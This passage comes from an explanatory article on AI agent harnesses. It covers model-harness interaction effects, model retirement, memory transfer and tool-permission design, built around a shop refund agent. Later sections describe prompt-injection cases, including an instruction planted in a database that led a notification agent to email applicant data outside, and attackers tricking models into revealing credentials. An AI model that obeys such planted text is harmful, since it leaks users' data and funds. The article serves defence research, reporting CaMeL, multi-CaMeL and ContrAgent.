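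This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a case that tests are unlikely to cover unless somebody thinks of it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change to how the program displayed Claude's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic says the bug arose where Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended thinking interact. All three shared the history, and the harness could delete part of it without causing an error because a request with less reasoning is still valid.

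On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, and the new lines set a maximum of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on any evaluation Anthropic ran. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

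An instruction about length had made the agent worse at programming. This resembles the interference that Lin and Liu describe, on a much larger scale, but the cause may have been more direct. A model can use the text between tool calls to work out its next step, so a limit on that text may also limit its planning. Anthropic does not say which explanation is right. It also reports the 3% drop on only one evaluation, without giving the evaluation's size or margin of error, so the figure is rough.

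The three changes started on different dates and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to test changes that might reduce quality for longer and release them gradually. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to continue testing the effect of each line by removing it.

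Testing a 200-line prompt by removing one line at a time requires 200 comparisons. But Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, and testing every pair of lines would require 19,900 comparisons.

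## Replacing the model or the harness

Anthropic added the length limit to Claude Code's prompt because Opus 4.7 wrote more than the model it replaced. A modular system should not need such adjustments. One benefit Parnas listed was that a module could change drastically without changes to the others.

Suppose a provider releases a cheaper model and the shop wants to use it in the refund agent. The old and new models both accept a list of messages and tool descriptions and return text or a tool call in the same format. An engineer changes the model's name in the harness, and the program runs without an error. But the interface only covers the format of the data passed between the model and the harness, and the harness usually relies on more than the format.

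### What the interface leaves unsaid

The interface does not specify which tools a model tends to call. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on the same set of work tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness but 25.9 in Goose. Goose gives the model a shell, a command line through which it can read any text file, but no separate tool for reading text. In 261 inspected Goose runs, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. It made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a reading tool. Other models used Goose's shell.

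These calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they can't account for the whole 39-point gap. In some Goose runs, Qwen worked out the main decisions but never wrote the required plan.

Models also differ in how they call a tool once they have found it. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a harness that could either list all its tools or hide them behind a search function. In the search version, the model had to find a tool and then call it through a general function named `tool_call`. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but called them directly by name, so the harness rejected the calls. The model scored the same as it did with the full list, but used three times as many tokens.

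A harness can have a flaw that appears only when the model writes long replies. Every reply has a maximum length, and harnesses differ in what they do when a model reaches it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 coding tasks in three harnesses. In Claude Code, the limit cut off replies in 52 runs, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode does not do this, and 34 of its runs ended with a reply cut off at the limit. All but one of those runs failed. OpenCode's pass rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two harnesses. When Liu and Han raised its limit and repeated the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that the limit contributed to the lower pass rate, although the increase could be due to chance ($p = 0.076$).

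Some mismatches at least produce an error. Kim (2026) found in *When the Model Retires* that replacement models sometimes reject the `max_tokens` parameter or any non-default temperature, so an application can still fail after its developer changes the model name.

Others leave no trace in the logs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that extend over several days. Kimi averaged 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode but only about 12 in both Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, and Pi CLI. Yet at least 99% of the runs in those two harnesses ended normally with a result that the benchmark could score. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, Kimi's reasoning at least once described an action it was about to take, but the reply contained neither an action nor any text. These empty replies cannot be the main cause of the low scores,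 because the runs that contained them scored almost the same as the other Pi CLI runs.

Prompts carry over imperfectly too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by LangChain, a company that makes agent software, in which a harness tuned for one model scored lower with another. Training can also make a model depend on its harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in a different one, while the original models varied far less. Developers who train a model and a harness together have to weigh any benefit against this loss.

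### The interaction term

These examples share a pattern that statisticians call interaction, which means that the effect of one choice depends on another. Let $Q_{mh}$ be the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. Write $\bar{Q}_{m\cdot}$ for the model's mean over all harnesses, $\bar{Q}_{\cdot h}$ for the harness's mean over all models, and $\bar{Q}_{\cdot\cdot}$ for the mean of all the scores. The interaction term is

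$$I_{mh} = Q_{mh} - \bar{Q}_{m\cdot} - \bar{Q}_{\cdot h} + \bar{Q}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

The interaction term is positive when a model and harness together score higher than their two averages predict, and negative when they score lower. If a new harness adds five points to every model's score, every interaction term is zero, and an engineer can choose the model and the harness separately. In the Harness-Bench scores, the term for Qwen3.8-27B in Goose is about −24. Two of the ten models got their best scores in Goose, so it is not a bad harness in general.

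*When Agents Fail* contains a case in which the ranking of two models reverses. The scores are the percentages of successful attempts at 45 software repair tasks:

| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 |
| Harness's mean | 33.3 | 47.5 | 40.4 |

For DeepSeek in Codex CLI, the interaction term is

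$$36.1 - 34.2 - 33.3 + 40.4 = 9.0$$

The term for MiniMax in OpenCode is also 9.0, and the other two are −9.0. MiniMax's mean is 12.5 points higher than DeepSeek's, so without interaction it would lead by 12.5 points in both harnesses. The interaction subtracts twice 9.0, or about 18 points, from that lead in Codex CLI and adds the same amount in OpenCode, so MiniMax trails by about 6 points in Codex CLI and leads by about 31 in OpenCode. In any two-by-two table, the ranking of the models reverses between harnesses exactly when twice the size of the interaction term exceeds the difference between the models' means.

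Each model attempted each task four times, so DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI is 10 successes in 180 attempts and could easily be due to chance. The interaction between model and harness is much harder to attribute to chance, because moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode raised MiniMax's score by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 4. A developer who had tested the two harnesses only with DeepSeek would have chosen Codex CLI, the worse one for MiniMax.

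The size of the term also depends on which models and harnesses are in the table, because adding a row or column changes the means.

### Why studies disagree about the harness

Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more, partly because they compare different models. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated that the effects of the models spanned a range of 0.451 and those of the harnesses a range of 0.087, about a fifth as wide. But the models ranged from GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest, to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model also ran in only two harnesses, a general one called Terminus-2 and its own developer's. The study therefore didn't test a model in another developer's harness, such as Claude in Codex CLI, where a mismatch seems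 most likely.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports almost the opposite. Its experiment used three models close together on a public leaderboard and three harnesses, ranging from a minimal one with no retries or checks to a full one that checks each step and can return to an earlier state. On 100 software repair tasks, the variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. The paper argues from this and other evidence that the harness often matters more than the model when comparable leading models work on long tasks. Limiting the claim to comparable models is reasonable, because developers usually choose between such models. But an experiment with similar models and deliberately different harnesses was likely to find more variance between the harnesses.

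The paper also counts six ranking reversals in nine comparisons and treats them as evidence of interaction. No interaction term calculated from its published scores is larger than 2.3 points. The models' scores were so close that very small differences reversed their order. All three models scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. This is close to what modularity is meant to provide, since a developer could have adopted the full harness without knowing which of the three models it would contain.

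The tasks matter as well. In MedicalHarness, five open-weight models each ran in five harnesses, with three runs of each of 107 medical tasks. Wang and colleagues divided the variation in average scores into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Harness | 12% |
| Interaction | 12% |
| Repeated runs of the same pair | 18% |

These are averages over four kinds of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variation. When agents worked through large sets of clinical data, where success was rare, differences between repeated runs alone accounted for 40%.

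A mechanism in a harness affects results only if the task triggers it. Wang and colleagues switched off the summaries of old history in their own harness. On browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's history then exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. On clinical calculations, which need much less history, the change had almost no effect. On browser tasks, switching off a planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 18 points but made no difference to Qwen's.

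Even if tests show that a harness suits a model on one task, it may not suit that model on another. *When Agents Fail* reports that, of the harnesses tested, Codex CLI produced Kimi K2.7's lowest score on software repair (10.6%) but its highest on LOCA-Bench (54.0%), a benchmark of planning over long contexts. The study ranks OpenCode first overall, even with any one model or benchmark left out, but the best harness overall can still be the wrong choice for a particular model and task.

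Wang and colleagues found that harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in how good its answers were. On questions that the model had answered in every harness, the best and worst harnesses' scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, in eight of ten combinations of model and task type. The share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 0.54. One harness, ZeroClaw, reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of Qwen's 96 runs on clinical calculations.

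### Adapters and the division of work

A benchmark needs an adapter, code that gives each task to the harness and collects the result. A poor adapter can make a good harness score poorly. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

A model's score can also depend on whether it runs in a standard harness or its developer's own. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standardised harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's harness. The six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points in SEAL, about half the 9.5-point gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. Claude Code might help other models just as much, so we can't tell from these two scores how much of the gap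 comes from an interaction between Opus 4.5 and Claude Code.

The harness can also do so much of the work that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scorer was also faulty because it checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were correct. Correcting only the scorer still left every model tied. When the researchers corrected the scorer and had the models do the harness's work, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude-Fable-5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

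This is a serious fault in a benchmark that ranks models. For the shop, though, the original arrangement has an advantage, because ordinary code that does a job reliably will keep doing it after the model is replaced. The $100 limit in the payment service will still hold for the same reason.

### Comparing a swap with a plain rerun

Most comparisons run each model-harness pair once or twice, so they cannot easily separate the effect of a harness from chance. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. On its 45 hardest tasks, 13% of outcomes switched between pass and fail in a typical rerun. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

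If a harness were better at certain tasks, it should keep winning them. Liu and Han compared two harnesses over two runs and looked at the tasks that had a winner in both runs. The same harness won both times on 5 tasks and the winner changed on 7, about what chance would produce.

No harness led consistently across the seven models. On the 445 other tasks, averaged over the four models tested on them, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and gives the model only a shell.

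There were exceptions, such as OpenCode's problem with long replies from Qwen. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but by less than 2 on the other 445. A single run can also mislead on the larger set. In the first run with that model, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on its own, but no difference was significant over both runs.

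Harness-Bench ran each combination of task, model and harness only once. For nine of its ten models, the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points, but chance alone would produce some difference. If rerunning the same model and harness gives scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest scores of seven equally good harnesses would differ by about 4 points on average. A study that Liu and Han cite found standard deviations above 1.5 points for repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, so chance probably explains part of these gaps. It can't explain all of them, because one harness, Nanobot, came last with six of the ten models.

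Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested it on another. Compared with using a single harness for all the models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. It changed the average score, which gives credit for partial work, by at most 0.14 points. The benefit seems real but small, except for a developer who would otherwise have used a pair like Qwen and Goose.

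The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Mature harnesses often give similar results on familiar coding tasks, but a missing mechanism or mismatched convention can lower the score of a particular model-harness pair by dozens of points. A developer can't tell from the interface which case applies.

Harnesses with similar pass rates can also differ greatly in cost. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that the most expensive of their three harnesses cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in passes. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the costs differed by only 3%.

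### What happens when a model retires

Many developers replace a model because its provider is retiring it. Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to code) that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and services. An estimated 82% of these migrations (95% interval: 79% to 84%) came after the shutdown date.

According to the abstract, these applications had already started to fail, but the paper's data don't support that for all of them. Two people read a sample of 300 commits. Of the genuine migrations after a shutdown, they classed 40% as repairs to a broken application, 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14% as tidying lists of models. Some of the applications may no longer have been in use. The method also misses developers who never migrated.

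Kim found four kinds of breakage. In the simplest, every request fails with an error. In the second, the replacement model rejects an old parameter. In the third, a developer had fixed the application to a dated version that then disappeared. The fourth is silent failure, which affected 14 of the 180 genuine migrations in the sample. The application's code caught the error and returned something plausible, such as an apology, an empty result or demonstration data. One application that identified dog breeds from photographs always answered "Golden Retriever". If the shop's harness treats a failed model call as "no refund due", customers may receive polite refusals for weeks before anyone notices.

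Most migrations looked easy. Applications that only sent prompts to a model changed a median of 2 files and added 6 lines. Applications with tools changed 5 files and added 63 lines. Those built on a fine-tuned model changed 14 files and added 693 lines, because the fine-tuned version became useless when the underlying model was retired.

About 3% of migrations were in code that already had an abstraction layer, which gives models from different providers a common interface. These developers migrated about as late as the rest. An abstraction layer can translate parameter names and message formats, but it can't make two models respond to a prompt the same way. Only 8% of the commits changed a prompt, and only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. Most developers changed the model name and apparently did not measure whether the application still worked as well.

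### Regressions behind a better average

A developer who does run a test suite may look only at the average, and a better average can hide many new failures. Let $f$ be the share of test cases whose outcome changes with the new model, and $g$ the net gain in the pass rate. If $w$ is the share of cases that were right and are now wrong, then $f - w$ is the share that improved. The net gain is $g = (f - w) - w$, so

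$$w = \frac{f - g}{2}$$

Suppose the shop has 200 test conversations, and the new model handles 170 correctly, compared with 160 for the old one, a net gain of 5 percentage points. If outcomes change in 26% of cases, as they did when Liu and Han changed the model on hard tasks, then $w$ is 10.5%. The new model gets 31 conversations right that the old one got wrong, and gets 21 wrong that the old one got right. If those 21 include most of the claims about gift cards, the shop has a serious problem that doesn't show up in the average.

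Some of the 21 may be due to chance, because rerunning the old model would also change some outcomes. The shop can check by running each conversation several times with both models. If the old model handles a case correctly in nine runs out of ten and the new model does so in two, the case is very probably a real regression.

### Memory written by another model

The new model also inherits whatever the old model stored. Suppose the old model wrote notes on thousands of customers for the refund agent. The memory layer will return those notes word for word, but the new model may use them differently or need details that the old one left out.

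Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with 48 artificial histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not guess them or know them from training. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each stored the histories and answered questions from their own store and from the other model's. For a store by model $A$ that model $B$ reads, the share of performance retained is

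$$R(A \to B) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with } A\text{'s store} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with its own store} - \text{chance}}$$

Accuracy from guessing was practically zero here, so a new model that answers 70% of questions correctly from its own notes and 56% from inherited ones would retain 80% of its performance.

Facts stored in a fixed form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", transferred almost perfectly between models, but with free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points or fell by 13.3, depending on which model replaced the other. The abstract presents this as strong dependence on the model that wrote the notes, but a large part of the effect may be that one model takes better notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. The results did not support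 the hypothesis the researchers had planned to test, that inherited notes reduce retained performance by more than five points on average over both directions of replacement.

Goyal and Ray also replaced the embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers so that a program can search for passages with similar meanings. The old and new versions both produced lists of 1,024 numbers, so a database could hold a mixture without reporting an error, even though the numbers meant different things in each version. Converting the whole store to the new version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while converting half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0. An interrupted upgrade could therefore leave an agent with worse recall than a completed one would, without any failed requests to alert anyone.

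A model can't restore facts that its predecessor never wrote down. When the researchers had a model rewrite the notes using only those notes, in all 48 cases it fell short of 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history, it reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The experiment used small models and artificial text, so the exact figures may not apply to the shop. But the need for the original record seems more general, so the shop should keep its customer conversations after a model has summarised them, as far as privacy rules allow.

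### What version pinning protects

Pinning means fixing a component to an exact version. With a hosted model, a developer requests a dated version, such as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. This prevents unannounced changes to the weights, so the shop's test results still apply to the model it uses. It doesn't prevent faults or changes in the serving layer, or changes in tools, stored notes or customers' behaviour.

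The shop should pin the harness too. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular coding harnesses. They also cite a result in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement with a fixed model but nearly doubled token use. But a pinned harness doesn't receive security fixes, so the shop has to review and apply those separately.

Pinning a hosted model works only until the provider shuts it down. After that, every request to the model fails, whereas a developer can keep using an old copy of a software library. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4, o1 and several other models on 23 October 2026. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of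 its retired models, but the shop's requests to those models would still fail. A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it for as long as it maintains the hardware and software.

Longer notice seems to help developers migrate before a shutdown. Kim found that 97% of migrations from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 62 days' notice, came after the shutdown, compared with 14% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. For an OpenAI model with 183 days' notice, 97% of migrations still came after the shutdown.

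Pinning is therefore most useful for choosing when to change and for changing one thing at a time. While the old model is available, the shop can run its test conversations on all four combinations of old or new model and current or revised harness. The four average scores give the interaction term, and the individual conversations show which cases got worse. After the shutdown, the shop can no longer run the old model in the revised harness, so it can't tell whether a new failure comes from the model, the harness or the combination.

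## Tools, permissions and isolation

The agent can move money only if the harness carries out a tool call, regardless of which model the shop pins or what the context window contains. Ordinary code handles the requested call and can refuse it whatever the model has written. This code can therefore provide the strongest guarantees in an agent system.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* divides controls into two kinds. Behavioural controls, such as prompts, model training and harness logic, influence what an agent tries to do. Infrastructure controls, such as isolated machines, credentials and network rules, determine what it can do. NVIDIA puts all harness logic in the first group, which seems too strict, because a coded limit on refunds still applies when the model requests a larger one. But if an agent can write to the harness's files, it can remove the limit.

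### One tool call, step by step

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), argues that failures at this boundary begin when a system treats a model's output as ready to execute. A careful harness runs several checks before executing the output. Suppose a customer, Ana, reports a broken vase, and the model proposes an $80 refund on order 5120 to account A-17.

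The harness first checks the proposal against the tool's schema. This guarantees that the payment code receives an order number, an account and an amount in the right format, but not that the values are correct. If the model has confused Ana's order with order 5102, the call still passes. A weak schema guarantees even less. If it accepts any number as the amount, −80 passes, and if it has no currency field, the payment code has to assume a currency.

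The next step is authorisation, in which code checks who is making the call and whether they may use this operation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. The model selects a refund to one account, but the agent probably has permission to refund every customer of the shop, so a refund to the wrong account is authorised too. The shop can prevent this error by removing the account field from the schema and having the harness take the account from Ana's login session.

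The policy check then tests this call against the shop's rules, such as the $100 limit. It guarantees that the call satisfied the written rules according to the data available at that moment, but the data may change before the payment goes out. For example, two simultaneous refunds may each be checked against an earlier total of zero. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The shop can prevent it by making the check and the payment a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

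If the connection drops after the payment service receives the refund request, the harness can't determine whether Ana was paid, and a retry might pay her twice. The usual solution is to attach a unique number to each refund and have the payment service issue only one refund per number. Retries are then safe as long as the harness reuses the number. But if the model receives the error and proposes the refund again, a harness that treats the proposal as a new call will give it a new number, and Ana may still be paid twice.

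The harness should write to the log before and after each tool call, because a crash in between could otherwise leave an action such as a refund with no record. If the agent can't write to the log directly, it can't alter the record of what it proposed, which checks the call passed and what the tool returned.

After a tool runs, the harness adds its result to the context. A schema for results can guarantee that the status is `paid`, `refused` or `pending`, but it can't make a free-text field safe, because the model may treat any text it reads as an instruction.

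### Credentials outside the model's reach

A credential is a secret, usually a long string of characters, that a service accepts as proof of permission. The simplest way to connect an agent to the payment service is to put the credential in the prompt or in a file that the agent's tools can read. If an attacker tricks the model into revealing the credential, they can use it from another computer, where the harness's checks and logs don't apply. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to keep secrets out of prompts and to assume that attackers may recover a prompt's contents.

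A safer design puts a separate program, often called a broker, between the agent and the payment service. The agent sends its request without a credential. The broker identifies the agent, checks the request against the policy, adds the credential and forwards the request. It then returns the reply without the credential. Because the credential never enters the model's context or any place its tools can read, the model can't reveal it.

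This prevents theft but not misuse. If the credential permits any refund in the shop, the agent can still send the broker a request for any refund that the policy allows, so the credential also needs a narrow scope. The credential for Ana's conversation could work only for order 5120 and expire after ten minutes, in addition to drawing on that order's separate $100 balance. The payment service would then reject a refund to another customer even if every earlier check had missed the mistake. The order number has to come from the shop's login system, because if the broker takes it from the model's output, the agent can get a credential for the wrong order.

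NVIDIA recommends setting up this boundary before the agent starts, so that the harness, its plugins and its tools all run inside it. Each subagent, an agent to which the first delegates work, gets its own environment with a fixed limit on its permissions. If developers instead offer a secure environment as a tool, the agent can bypass it. NVIDIA develops OpenShell, a product built on this design, and the post contains no measurements of how well it works.

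### Separating the plan from the data

Scoped credentials limit the damage a misled agent can do, but an attacker can still mislead it into misusing the access it has. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan.

CaMeL uses two models, following a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. In a simplified notation, if $u$ is the user's request, $d$ the tool descriptions and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ the values that arrive while the program runs, then

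$$P = \text{Planner}(u, d), \qquad \text{tool calls} = P(v_1, \dots, v_n).$$

An attacker who controls some of the values can influence which path the agent takes through $P$, but cannot add a step to $P$. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this isn't enough. A program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and emails Bob the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't make the agent delete files, but can supply a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, and can refuse to send a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

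CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That suits an assistant working for its owner, but the refund agent's users are customers, and some of them may lie. The shop would have to write the request itself and treat Ana's message as data. Even then, if the program pays whenever the quarantined model reports damage, a false report can trigger a payment without adding a step to the program.

The guarantee can also fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gets data from a database agent and passes instructions to a notification agent. They asked it to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their programs. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the notification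 agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Both versions were tested on a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in emails, web pages and other tool results. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, most of the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 (a 36.1% success rate) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%), and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

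Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from the last result that a strong model doesn't need CaMeL. They point out that the benchmark may not contain the attacks that would work, and that in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested. The 0.2% is likewise the rate for a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knows about the weakness between agents would probably succeed more often. The tests also had CaMeL's data policies switched off, so they measured only how well it protects the plan.

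This protection makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered these rates by another 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its plan before it had any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that one is needed, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it. In several runs, a subagent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, which the calling program used without detecting the substitution.

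Other evaluations report larger drawbacks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL, tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, had a perfect security score but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% for a method that only marks untrusted text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) cites a result from another benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), in which CaMeL scored 0% on open-ended tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simpler defences because the model has to write a whole program. *AgentSys*, *Agent-Sentry* and *ToolFence* all propose competing systems, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL. But a system that has to plan before it sees the data is likely to score low on open-ended tasks.

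### Rules about the order of calls

Some of the shop's rules concern a sequence of calls. A refund may be acceptable after an approval and forbidden before it, although the call itself is identical. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a system called ContrAgent to enforce such rules. The assumptions and guarantees in its contracts are formulas about the sequence of calls. In this notation, $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The approval rule is

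$$(\neg\,\text{refund} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{approval}) \;\lor\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{refund}.$$

The rule is satisfied if an approval occurs and no refund comes before it, or if no refund ever occurs. The second condition is needed to allow conversations with neither a refund nor an approval.

ContrAgent tracks each formula as a small state machine. This one starts in the state "not approved", and an approval moves it to "approved". A refund in the "not approved" state would break the rule, so ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs. It then sends the model a short explanation, for example that the agent must check the policy first. Counters handle limits on amounts or on the number of calls. The check uses no language model, so the same sequence always gets the same verdict.

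Xiao and colleagues give an example of a refund contract that requires an approval and sets a limit of $42. After an approval, ContrAgent blocks the call if the agent proposes a $50 refund, but allows a $40 refund for the wrong customer because this contract doesn't compare the account with the customer's. ContrAgent can make that comparison only if somebody writes it into the contract.

ContrAgent can't force an agent to act. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation message after every refund, $\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{confirmation})$. An unfinished conversation can't definitively break this rule, because the confirmation may still come. ContrAgent can remind the agent at the end of the conversation and record a failure if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation.

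Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which contains customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits only some requests. The test used 40 tasks per field.

| How the procedure reaches the agent | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | – |
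| In the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent checks each call | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model both prevented most violations, but they also stopped the agent from doing much of its permitted work. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. A shop could therefore keep its contracts when it replaces its model, although the weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks (68% instead of 90%).

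These results are strong partly because SOPBench's rules are easy to check from tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a rule, ContrAgent detected about 75% of them. The researchers attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

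The contracts gave weaker protection against planted instructions. In recorded AgentDojo runs by 22 models, they reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. They identified legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real shop wouldn't have. About 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, which no check on calls can prevent.

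CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, applies similar rules to a CaMeL program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker explores every possible path through them to look for a violation. If it finds one, the privileged model receives the path that breaks the rules and revises its program. In one example, a security team disconnects compromised computers from its network. If a plan would disconnect a computer without approval, CaMeLoT rejects it at the start instead of after a long investigation.

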